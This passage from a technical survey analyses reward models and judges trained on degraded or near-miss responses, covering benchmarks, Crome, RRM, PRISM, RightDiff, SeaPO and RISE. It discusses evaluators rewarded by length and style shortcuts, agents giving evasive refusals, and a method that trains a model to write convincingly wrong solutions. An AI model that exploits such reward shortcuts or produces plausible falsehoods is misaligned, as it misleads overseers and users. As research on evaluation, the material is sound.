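For a wider range of errors, the benchmark also includes natural negatives, which are mistakes that various models made when they attempted the same task, and rule-based negatives, which come from fixed templates. A template might drop the user's budget limit, swap one entity for a similar one or repeat a failed tool call unchanged. Natural attempts make up 70% of the benchmark's trajectories, edited ones 22% and rule-based ones 8%.

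The researchers discard an edited trajectory if the edit unintentionally contradicts a tool output, changes what the user asked for, or makes the two trajectories easy to tell apart by length or formatting. Language models then compare the two trajectories in each pair directly, and the researchers keep the pair only if the models confirm the label. Two people who checked 291 pairs agreed well with each other (0.71 to 0.86, corrected for chance). However, the language-model comparison removes both mislabeled pairs and correctly labeled pairs whose flaw is too subtle for the models to detect, so the benchmark probably understates how often reward models miss the subtlest edits.

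No evaluator did well. The general-purpose language model Qwen-Plus had the highest average, 70.0%, and the best reward model of the standard design, with 70 billion parameters, reached 69.2%. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored about 66%, so their strong resistance to style bias on RM-Bench didn't mean they could judge agents reliably. The main results break accuracy down by scenario rather than by the origin of the negative, so they don't show whether evaluators misjudged edited trajectories more often than natural mistakes.

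Two reward models appear in both RM-Bench and Plan-RewardBench, so their safety scores can be used to roughly compare blatant and subtle errors within one domain. RM-Bench pairs a clear refusal with full compliance. Plan-RewardBench also includes late refusals, made after the agent has progressed toward the harm, and weak refusals, in which the agent blames a missing tool.

| Reward model | Safety accuracy, RM-Bench | Safety accuracy, Plan-RewardBench |
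|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 88.7 | 49.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.5 | 54.9 |

Both models fall to roughly chance, probably in part because the flaw is subtle. But Plan-RewardBench has only 51 safety pairs, and its trajectories are much longer than a single answer. The rejected trajectories also average nearly twice as many tokens as the chosen ones, so a preference for length could account for some of the drop.

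Wang, Hu and colleagues also describe a counterpart of style bias, in which evaluators often preferred agents that called a tool when none was needed, as though more activity meant more help. Other failures were about content, such as when a user changed a request halfway through and weak judges often rewarded the agent that carried out the original plan.

### Whether the missed errors matter to the policy

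A reward model's mistakes on a benchmark are harmful only if they make the resulting policy worse. Liu and colleagues tested this with four reward models, each trained on a different dataset of the same size, and a policy trained against each one. Across math, code and safety tasks, accuracy on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.55 with the policy's performance. Accuracy on the older RewardBench, which typically pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, had a correlation of 0.21.

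The evidence for the first correlation is weak, although the paper's abstract calls the correlation strong. Its p-value is 0.07, so a correlation at least this large would arise by chance about one time in fourteen if there were no relationship. The p-value is consistent with twelve data points, which would mean that each of the four reward models appears three times, once for each kind of task. The researchers also used hard accuracy for math and safety but normal accuracy for code, because they say code answers mostly share one style. Choosing a different measure for each task makes a correlation easier to find.

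*Aligning Agents via Planning* has more direct evidence for selection, the simpler use of a reward model. In a test of tool use, an agent made four attempts at each task and an evaluator picked one. Always picking the first attempt scored 48.7, and always picking the best would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus, the best evaluator on Plan-RewardBench, raised the score to 55.1, about half the possible gain. An evaluator that was near chance on the benchmark reached 49.4, and three others fell in between, almost exactly in order of their benchmark accuracy. The pattern is clear, though the sample is small, with only five evaluators and one agent.

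Training a policy is more complicated, because it changes which responses the policy produces. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this for policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. In their simplest setting, each response has a number (its logit) that determines its probability, and the number changes at the rate

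π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y, r(y) is the response's reward, and V is the average reward of the policy's responses.

Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.1, and all the rest have reward −1. (The rewards are from one of the paper's experiments, and the probabilities are invented.) The expected reward V is then −0.8. The best response's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018, and the mediocre one's at 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, almost nine times as fast. The policy therefore moves toward the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would prevent this, and Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can speed up learning.

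They call other errors benign. If the reward model ranks two bad responses in the wrong order but scores both below V, the policy generally moves away from both. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces also have little effect. The harmful errors are high scores for bad responses and middling scores for bad responses that the policy produces often, since the policy can get stuck on those too.

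In the chicken example, suppose a reward model scores "at least 64 °C" nearly as high as "at least 74 °C". This scoring error is harmful if the policy often gives the wrong figure, because the wrong answer then scores well above average, but it hardly matters if the policy never gives that figure. By this reasoning, developers should plant mistakes that their policy makes. RM-Bench's math and code errors meet a version of this standard, since GPT-4o made them without being told to. Its chat errors needed a jailbreak, so a well-trained policy may rarely make similar ones.

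Shang and colleagues also used the theory to define harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each and compared standard and harm-aware accuracy with the improvement that followed. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

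That is a reason to be cautious about any benchmark score, including RM-Bench's, but it is weaker evidence about near-misses in particular. The main experiment used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of true quality, so a subtle error that ArmoRM also missed was not counted. The researchers report similar trends with a GPT model as the judge, though that model would also miss some errors.

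### From a missed error to a training pair

None of these benchmarks tests whether training on similar pairs would correct the failures. Near-miss pairs are probably the wrong fix for errors that models miss because of style, since they did not remove the preference for length in the three-feature example.

Reward models may miss errors of content because detecting them requires specific knowledge. Recognizing that the rounding function is wrong, for example, requires knowledge of how Python rounds 14.5. A preference pair only labels one function as better. The reward model might connect that label to what its base model already learned about Python, or it might learn a shortcut, such as giving a lower score to any use of the built-in function. Xie and colleagues found that updates are weaker when the model represents the two responses similarly, which would slow either kind of learning.

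A change that improves accuracy on one benchmark can also reduce it on another. In *Patterning in Practice*, a second version of the reweighting, with separate targets for each domain, raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. Items from RewardBench 2 were not used to calculate the weights. Training experiments such as those with RightDiff and with Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, are therefore a better guide to whether degraded responses improve a reward model.

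## Reward models and judges trained on degraded responses

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, trains a reward model on an ordinary preference dataset with edited copies of responses added. The natural comparison is a cruder method that uses answers to unrelated questions as the bad responses. Other projects have trained language-model judges and step-by-step graders on other kinds of bad responses. Nearly all of this training raised benchmark accuracy, but none of the experiments varies severity alone, so any evidence about its effect comes from comparisons that also change other things.

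### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to edit the responses. Gemini identifies five attributes for each prompt. For each attribute, it writes a copy of the chosen response that is worse only in that attribute and a copy of the rejected response that is better in it. Each original pair yields ten edited responses, and each is paired with the response it came from.

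Because an edit can also change length or other spurious features, Crome reuses the same two responses under an unrelated prompt and labels them as tied. Suppose the two chicken answers, "at least 74 °C" and "serve it raw", appear under a request for the capital of Peru. Neither is any use, so the model should score them equally, whatever their length or tone. The loss for such a pair is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

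The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two responses score equally (Δ = 0), and rises to 1.55 when either scores 3 points above the other. Training adds these losses, with equal weight, to the Bradley–Terry losses of the other pairs.

Crome's filter keeps the edited pairs that are hard for the baseline reward model. It keeps a tied pair only if the baseline's preference probability is above 0.7 or below 0.3, which means the baseline scores one useless answer clearly higher than the other, probably because of a spurious feature. After checking and filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

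### How bad Crome's edits are

Judging by its prompts alone, Crome trains on blatant flaws. It prompts Gemini to write a "significantly degraded" response and to degrade it further if the first attempt falls short. The checking prompt also rejects subtle reductions in quality.

The worked example in the paper is more mixed. A user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. To reduce accuracy, Gemini writes that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and that the two causes "are really the same thing", errors that many readers would notice at once. To reduce clarity, it deletes the sentence explaining that the gases trap heat, along with an example about cleared forests. The remaining text is true and reads well, so a reader who hadn't seen the original might miss the flaw. The deletion also makes the answer less complete, although the edit wasn't supposed to affect completeness.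 To worsen the format, Gemini removes the table the user asked for. All five degraded copies passed the check.

The filter then shifts this mixture toward flaws that the baseline reward model misses. An edit like "serve it raw" would easily pass the language model's check for significance, but a decent baseline already scores it far below the good answer, so the filter removes it. The remaining pairs have flaws like "64 °C", which a language model rates as significant when given both versions and the attribute to examine. The baseline still gives the flawed version at least a one-in-five chance of being better.

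So the word "significantly" in the prompt is a poor guide to what the reward model trains on. The experiments can't show whether asking for subtle flaws would have worked better, because the ablations vary the tied pairs and the editing model, one at a time, but not the severity instruction.

### Edited copies against off-topic answers

Robust reward model (RRM) training, a 2024 method, creates negatives without editing responses. As Srivastava and colleagues describe it, RRM pairs a relevant answer with an answer to a different prompt and labels the off-topic one as worse. It also adds pairs meant to reduce the influence of features unrelated to the prompt. An off-topic answer is about as blatant as an error can be to anyone who has read the prompt.

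The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three training runs. The pairwise models read both responses together and predict which is better, while the Bradley–Terry models score each response separately.

| Model and training data | Average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, original data | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
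| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, original data | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome has a higher average than RRM in both designs, and the averages vary little between runs. The largest part of its lead comes from safety. Training on off-topic answers teaches a model to check relevance, which doesn't help much when two responses to a dangerous request are both on topic.

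The result is much less clear on Chat-Hard, the category of difficult chat comparisons, where near-miss training ought to help. With Bradley–Terry training, RRM beats Crome there by more than 3 points. The paper has six such comparisons (three base models in two designs), and RRM wins three of them on Chat-Hard. RRM also wins by 72.0 to 68.8 in a further test in which a weaker model did Crome's editing.

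RRM improved Chat-Hard accuracy over the original data by 7 to 13 points in all six comparisons. This is evidence against the view that only near-miss errors can teach fine distinctions. A likely explanation is that the off-topic answer is usually a good answer to something else. It is as likely to be long, polished and well formatted as the chosen one, so none of these features predicts the label. In the three-feature example, blatant pairs taught the model to score length because the good response was better in every respect. A blatant flaw doesn't cause this problem when it is the only flaw, so whether a flaw occurs alone may matter more than whether it is subtle.

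The comparison is still a poor test of severity. Crome's rejected responses are edited copies, while RRM takes its own from elsewhere in the data, but Crome also adds improved copies, builds its ties differently, and uses Gemini to identify what matters for each prompt. Gemini's input doesn't explain the whole gap, since Crome with the weaker editor still averaged 85.2, against 82.5 for RRM. The training sets are at least similar in size.

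Some of Crome's improvement also comes from ties rather than from degraded responses. Srivastava and colleagues trained a version on the edited pairs without any ties, and on average it did worse than every version with ties on both RewardBench and reWordBench. reWordBench tests whether a reward model's ranking survives changes such as paraphrases or extra quotation marks.

On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, Crome was no better than the plain model (74.0% against 74.6% in the pairwise design). On reWordBench, it reached 72.7%, against 60.0% for the plain model. One would expect this pattern if Crome mainly removed shortcuts. The shortcuts in UltraFeedback also work on its held-out pairs, so using them does not lower a model's accuracy there.

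The improvement carries over to selection. When pairwise models chose among 32 responses to each RewardBench prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the plain model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. On harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time when Crome chose among 32 responses and 42.1% when the plain model did. With only two responses to choose from, the rate was about 32% for both models, so having more candidates led even Crome to pick harmful answers more often.

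### What Crome's theorem covers

Srivastava and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for editing one attribute at a time. Suppose k attributes cause quality, ℓ spurious ones don't, and each is either present or absent. The true reward is a weighted sum of the causal attributes and of products of pairs of them, with most weights equal to zero. The learner isn't given the list of causal attributes, so it may also put weight on the spurious ones.

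Now assume an ideal edit, which flips one causal attribute and leaves everything else as it was. The spurious attributes are identical in the two versions, so on their own they can't explain any difference in reward. (They can still enter through products with the flipped attribute.) Given m edited pairs, the proof considers a regression that fits the reward differences with the smallest total weight. Up to a constant factor, its error is at most

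T × [4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)]

where T is the total size of the true weights, leaving out a few of the largest. The attraction of the result is that ℓ appears only inside a logarithm. With k = 5, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 only about doubles the number of pairs needed to keep the second term constant. A developer wouldn't have to know what the spurious attributes are, or even how many there are.

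The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. In the proof, "a few of the largest" means fewer than k/80 weights. With Crome's five attributes that is none, so T includes every weight, and the first term alone allows an error larger than the true weights. The regression is also given the exact size of each reward difference, whereas a real reward model is told only which response is labeled better. Srivastava and colleagues don't expect to get the ideal edit in practice, which is why Crome needs the tied pairs. They call the guarantees indicative of a potential mechanism.

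The theorem gives no guidance on how severe a degradation should be, because its attributes have only two values. Under the theorem, changing "74 °C" to "64 °C" and changing it to "serve it raw" are the same change from accurate to inaccurate.

### Good text in the wrong place

Nobody wrote RRM's off-topic answers to be bad, so they contain no traces of deliberate damage. The same method can produce subtler errors if the text is moved to a context closer to its original one.

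In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a judge, a language model that compares two responses, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. For each instruction, a model writes a normal answer. It then changes the instruction slightly and writes a good answer to the changed version, which becomes the rejected response to the original. If a question about the safe cooking temperature for chicken is changed to ask about steak, the new answer gives a temperature that is right for steak but wrong for chicken. The rejected response isn't guaranteed to be worse, though. If the question is changed to ask about turkey, the new answer is also right for chicken, because the official temperature for both is 74 °C.

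Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model directly for bad answers to the same set of reasoning instructions. The judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B, scored 75.4 on RewardBench before training. Training on those answers raised the score to 80.7, while training on answers to changed instructions raised it to 83.8 (83.5 in one of the paper's tables).

This comparison is cleaner than the one between Crome and RRM because the instructions, the judge and the training procedure stay the same. It favors bad responses that are good except in the respect that matters. But the two sets of responses probably differ in both the kind and the severity of their flaws, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. A model asked for a bad answer might make it bad in several ways at once, or might produce one that is hardly bad.

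The topic of the instructions mattered at least as much. Applying the same procedure to coding instructions gave a score of only 79.4. On Chat-Hard, training with reasoning instructions raised the judge's accuracy from 58.9 to 70.6, while training with coding instructions lowered it to 55.9.

A degraded mathematical solution can differ even less from a good one. Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) reports that these models accept far too many wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open model, accepted 69% of the wrong steps in the PRMBench benchmark and rejected only 4% of the right ones. Part of the cause is that most steps in the training data are correct, since even a failed solution usually starts well. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human-labeled steps,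 73% are correct.

Accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting right ones when a developer samples many answers and keeps one. Consider a grader that only says yes or no. Let p be the share of sampled answers that are right and α the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and suppose that it accepts every right answer. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is

p / [p + (1 − p)α]

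Drawing more samples doesn't change this share. If 30% of the answers are right, the ceiling is 38% for α = 0.69 and 48% for α = 0.47. A grader that accepts no wrong answers but rejects many right ones has no such ceiling and just needs more samples. (Graded scores can escape this exact limit, and error rates for steps don't translate directly into error rates for answers.)

Agrawal and colleagues propose a remedy called PRISM. Given a partial solution, it uses the correct next step as the chosen response and a later step from the same solution as the rejected response. In solving a quadratic equation, for example, the rejected step might state the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. That step is rejected because it comes too early, even though it is fluent, relevant and possibly true.

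They considered three other sources of wrong steps. Steps from other problems would often be too easy to recognize as wrong, because they have nothing to do with the solution so far. Deliberately corrupted steps could contain superficial traces of the corruption, which the model would learn to detect instead of the error. Wrong steps written by a model to be deceptive would need extra generation, filtering or human checks. These arguments are reasonable, but the ablations don't include any of the three alternatives. The second objection applies directly to Crome, whose improved copies and tied pairs can be read as an answer to it.

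Later steps have their own labeling problem. Solving 2x + 1 = 7 by writing x = 3 straight away is brief, but few teachers would mark the step wrong. A model trained to reject it may learn to penalize skipped steps.

The ablations start from the Qwen model. "Annotated pairs" are right and wrong steps that people had already labeled, and PRMScore is the benchmark's overall score.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Right steps rejected (%) | PRMScore |
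|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| 12,000 annotated pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 | 67.0 |
| The same pairs, easy ones first | 60.6 | 7.2 | 67.3 |
| 132,000 pairs including later steps, each step labeled separately | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| 132,000 pairs including later steps, compared in pairs, easy ones first | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

The later steps barely helped when the model learned to label each step separately. With a loss that compares the two steps, the model trained with them accepted far fewer wrong steps but rejected more correct ones, and its overall score was only 0.7 points higher than with the annotated pairs alone. The larger set also has eleven times as many pairs, and no run used that many ordinary pairs, so the drop in accepted errors may be partly due to the amount of data.

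Other results are mixed. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, a combined measure of accuracy rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on one set of olympiad problems. A small policy trained with PRISM's scores solved 42.5% of the grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the original model's scores, but did slightly worse on two harder benchmarks. Using later steps as negatives looks promising for reducing overgenerous scores, but the evidence that it helps find errors in general is weak.

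### Whether the model uses the intended difference

A model can base its verdict on something other than the intended flaw, even when that flaw is cleanly isolated and the label is correct. Developers can't easily tell what a standard reward model relied on, because it outputs a single number, but they can check a judge's reasons if it writes them out.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned this check into a training signal, using existing preference pairs without planted flaws. The judge lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. A difference is material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or compliance with an explicit instruction. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the responses on each criterion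 and names a winner.

A much larger model first writes a reference list of material differences and criteria for each pair, and Chen and colleagues keep the list only if that model's verdict agrees with the existing label. During reinforcement learning, another model matches the judge's claims to the items on the list, one to one. The reward is

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores / number of reference items)

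If the reference list has three items and the judge's claims match two of them, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the judge earns 0.5 for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. Long lists of claims don't help, because the number of claims that count is capped at the number of reference items.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column is the share of verdicts that were right but lacked matching evidence.

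| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right without matching evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked examples | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then reward for the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then reward for verdict and evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict improved the judge on RewardBench and made it worse on RM-Bench, where a wrong answer is often longer or better formatted than the right one. The judge had apparently found shortcuts that predict ordinary labels. The last column is partly circular, because the full method trains the judge to match reference lists of the same sort. The RM-Bench result doesn't have that weakness, and it is the better reason to believe that the evidence reward works. (The paper's claim to lead all open reward models deserves less trust, since its comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.)

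Planted flaws would suit this kind of training well. Chen and colleagues needed a model with 397 billion parameters to identify which differences matter, and its list can be wrong. A developer who changed "74 °C" to "64 °C" already knows the answer and can write the reference list without a model. The severity of the flaws would also matter less, because a judge could no longer earn the full reward on a blatant pair by pointing to length. *RIGHTDIFF* doesn't test its training method with planted flaws, and the combination wouldn't work for a reward model that outputs only a number.

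### Which pairs to keep

All four projects discard some of their pairs, but they disagree about which ones deserve to stay.

| Method | A pair stays in training if |
|---|---|
| Crome (edited pairs) | the baseline gives the wrong side a probability above 0.2 |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | the current judge picks the labeled winner at least once in 15 attempts |
| PRISM | the model already scores the right step at least 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
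| RightDiff (reinforcement learning) | the judge picks the labeled winner in 2 to 6 of 8 attempts |

The sharpest disagreement is over pairs that the model confidently misranks. Crome keeps them as the most informative examples, while PRISM drops them because, according to Agrawal and colleagues, they are usually too hard to learn from reliably.

Giving the judge repeated attempts at each pair is a compromise between removing mislabeled pairs and keeping hard ones, and the rules vary a lot in strictness. Suppose the judge agrees with a mislabeled pair's label only 10% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the pair has a 79% chance of surviving the rule that Wang and colleagues use, which requires only one agreement in 15 attempts, and a 19% chance of surviving RightDiff's rule. A correctly labeled pair that the judge gets right only 10% of the time has the same chances, so the stricter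 rule also discards more of the hardest correctly labeled pairs.

None of the projects tests its rule against another on the same data. PRISM's choice is the most surprising. It trained on 12,000 of roughly 26,000 annotated pairs, and the pairs it left out include those in which the model scored a wrong step above a right one, which is the mistake PRISM aims to correct. People had labeled those steps, so many of the discarded labels were probably right.

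## Language models trained directly on pairs with injected errors

Severity has been tested more directly for policies than for reward models. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) had a language model degrade the same good responses to four levels of severity, then trained a separate policy on each set.

They trained with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a relative of DPO. DPO raises the probability of each chosen response relative to its rejected partner, using a frozen copy of the original policy as the baseline. KTO serves the same purpose but uses single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need matched pairs.

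If π is the policy in training, π₀ the frozen copy and β a constant, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores, so the results are relevant to reward models. They are only indirectly relevant, though, because researchers grade a policy on the answers it writes and a reward model on how it ranks answers. A policy's probabilities also have to add up to 1, unlike a reward model's scores.

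Suppose a policy writes the correct "74 °C" with probability 0.5 and the incorrect "64 °C" with probability 0.2. If training lowers these to 0.4 and 0.02, the bracket rises from 0 to 2.1 and the loss falls, although the policy is now less likely to give the correct figure. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes this failure in pairs of tool calls that differ by only a few tokens, where the updates were weak and the probability of the correct token tended to fall. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the rejected responses, which dominate the loss.

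Blatant errors carry a different risk, because the policy may already give them a very low probability. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), once a rejected response is extremely improbable, lowering its probability further teaches the policy little and can also lower the probability of good responses. A policy can therefore do badly when trained on very subtle or very blatant errors, for reasons that don't apply to a reward model.

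### Four levels of severity

Rao and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, the dataset Crome also uses, which has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, one response serves as the good example. The baseline picks one of the other three at random as the bad example. SeaPO instead has the model to be trained rewrite the good response with an error in it. In the main version, the errors are an equal mix of wrong facts or calculations, faulty logic and made-up information.

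Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 64.3 across seven tests before training, 65.7 after training with UltraFeedback's own bad responses, and 70.2 after training with the planted errors. Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters gained 2 to 3 points over their scores before training. Meta's Llama3-8B gained 3.6 points on average but got worse at mathematics and reasoning. Most of its gain came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods.

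For the severity experiment, the prompts named a level but no type of error. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Untrained | Minor | Moderate | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 47.2 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 72.5 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 62.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.5 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 88.7 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
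| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.8 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| TruthfulQA, single answer | 42.4 | 49.8 | 52.3 | 55.6 | 45.7 |
| TruthfulQA, share of probability | 59.3 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 61.3 |
| Average | 64.3 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 64.4 |

The average rises steadily up to major errors and then drops almost to where it started. Rao and colleagues conclude that bad responses need recognizable errors but must still be of reasonable quality.

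The best error level varies by task. MATH scores highest with minor errors and BBH with critical ones, while GSM8K, which tests grade-school arithmetic, falls below its score before training at every level. The rise in the average from minor to major errors comes entirely from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, as the other four scores fall by 0.7 points in total. The average also counts TruthfulQA twice, and without it the lead of major over minor errors shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.1.

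TruthfulQA deserves some extra weight because it is the test most like a reward model's work. Its second score measures how much of the policy's probability goes to the true answers among a fixed set of candidates, so the policy is rating answers it did not write. On both TruthfulQA scores, policies trained on major errors did best and those trained on critical errors did worst.

The size of these effects is open to doubt. *SeaPO* reports scores of 47.2 on MATH and 72.5 on GSM8K for the untrained model, but *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports 74.4 and 91.8 for the same model. *SeaPO*'s test procedure evidently gave the model no credit for many problems it can solve. The procedure counts exact matches, so some of the changes may reflect how the trained models formatted their answers. Even training with critical errors, which barely changed the average, raised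 the MATH score by 6 points. *SeaPO* also gives only one result per error level, from a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how much the averages would vary if the training were repeated.

### What the four levels contain

The levels describe the number of errors. Minor means few, major means many, and critical means the answer is almost entirely incorrect. An answer with six small wrong figures could therefore count as major although a reader might notice none of them, and an answer with one absurd claim could count as minor. The experiment varies how much of the answer is wrong, which also changes how easy the errors are to notice, to an unknown degree.

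The type of error mattered about as much as the amount. When the type was specified, the average score ranged from 68.3 for wrong facts and calculations alone to 70.7 for a mix of faulty logic and invented content. This 2.4-point range is slightly wider than the gap between minor and major errors. The scores for major errors are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for errors of no particular type, so both sets appear to come from the same run.

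Rao and colleagues checked the edited responses in two ways, but neither check measures how often an edited response is worse than the original. In the first, two large language models judged whether responses contained a given type of error. Qwen2.5-72B found invented content in 6,515 of the original responses and 47,069 of the edited ones. Across both judges and all three error types, the counts for edited responses range from 38,894 to 47,069. The paper doesn't give the total number of responses judged. If there was one edited response for each of the 64,000 prompts, the judges failed to find the requested error in about 26% to 39% of them.

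The second check is easy to misread. Two judges compared 1,000 responses at each level and also scored them from 1 to 10.

| Bad responses | Score (Qwen / DeepSeek) | Win rate (Qwen / DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's own | 6.87 / 7.09 | – |
| Minor errors | 7.30 / 7.43 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Moderate errors | 7.05 / 7.22 | 0.70 / 0.67 |
| Major errors | 6.51 / 6.93 | 0.64 / 0.60 |
| Critical errors | 3.46 / 4.73 | 0.30 / 0.25 |

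The win rates compare each edited response with UltraFeedback's own bad response to the same prompt, which is why the first row has no win rate. The instructions told the judges to ignore factual errors completely and to look at structure, fluency, relevance, depth and consistency. The win rate of 0.71 for minor pairs therefore doesn't show that most of them were mislabeled. It shows that a lightly damaged copy of a good answer is usually better written than the bad answer it replaces.

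Critical errors may have failed because the responses containing them are, judging by their scores, badly written as well as wrong. A model can therefore learn to avoid them without learning anything about facts, much as the three-feature model learned to reward length from blatant pairs. Writing quality also drops between minor and major errors, but by less. Length can also help a model identify bad responses, since Rao and colleagues observed that answers with invented content were often noticeably shorter. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* guards against this by giving the largest share of its bad responses to replacement errors, which swap one item for another, so length is a less useful clue.

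### Ten wrong tokens in a correct solution

Xu and colleagues focused on subtle errors. They found that about 75% of the errors Alibaba's Qwen2-7B made on MATH were slips within an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a dropped term. Their method, RISE, injects errors of the same kinds.

For each problem, RISE samples five solutions from the model and picks one correct and one incorrect solution as an ordinary preference pair. The same model then edits the steps of the correct solution by replacing, swapping or deleting parts of them. An edit changes around ten tokens, and a filter removes edits that change too much. For the edited pairs, DPO compares only the correct step with its damaged copy, given the correct steps before it. RISE also adds a loss term that raises the probability of the correct step whenever it falls below its original value.

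The table compares the sources of training data. The last row comes from a separate comparison in which the model learned only by imitating the correct solutions.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Sampled pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
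| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 | – | – |

Training on edited pairs alone worked about as well as training on sampled pairs with natural mistakes, and using both worked best. Adding the edited pairs to the sampled ones raised MATH scores by 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, although it also increased the amount of training data. The extra loss term added 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the falling probabilities were a mild problem here.

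Imitating correct solutions (last row) gave Qwen 59.1 on MATH, more than either kind of pair alone, so most of its improvement in mathematics didn't require any bad responses. The bad responses seem to have helped on HumanEval, where imitation cut the model's score from 43.9 to 31.1, while RISE raised it to 47.5 and DPO on sampled pairs to 45.1.

Xu and colleagues varied the limit on the size of an edit, but didn't compare subtle errors with blatant ones. Relaxing the limit from the strictest setting to the loosest lowered GSM8K accuracy from 88.5% to 87.7%, or about eleven of 1,319 questions. MATH accuracy was 59.3% at both settings and peaked at 59.9% in between. Naming the types of error in the prompt also hardly mattered, since a prompt that only asked for some error in the step gave 88.3% on GSM8K and 59.7% on MATH.

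The benefit also depends on which mistakes the model makes. RISE solved no additional problems on the AIME competition exam, where Xu and colleagues say failures don't come from subtle slips. For the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, RISE beat DPO trained on sampled pairs by about half a point on GSM8K and by less than a tenth of a point on MATH.

### A model trained to be convincingly wrong

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* produces near-misses by training a model to write wrong solutions from scratch, rather than by editing correct ones. The method is called Plausible Negative Samples (PNS). The generator starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learns by reinforcement learning with the usual goal reversed. Its reward depends on two quality grades between 0 and 1: m, from a reward model trained on correct and incorrect solutions, and c, from a language model that judges the reasoning.

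| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Properly formatted, wrong answer | 1 + 0.5m + 0.5c |
| Properly formatted, right answer | 0.5c |
| Badly formatted | −1 |

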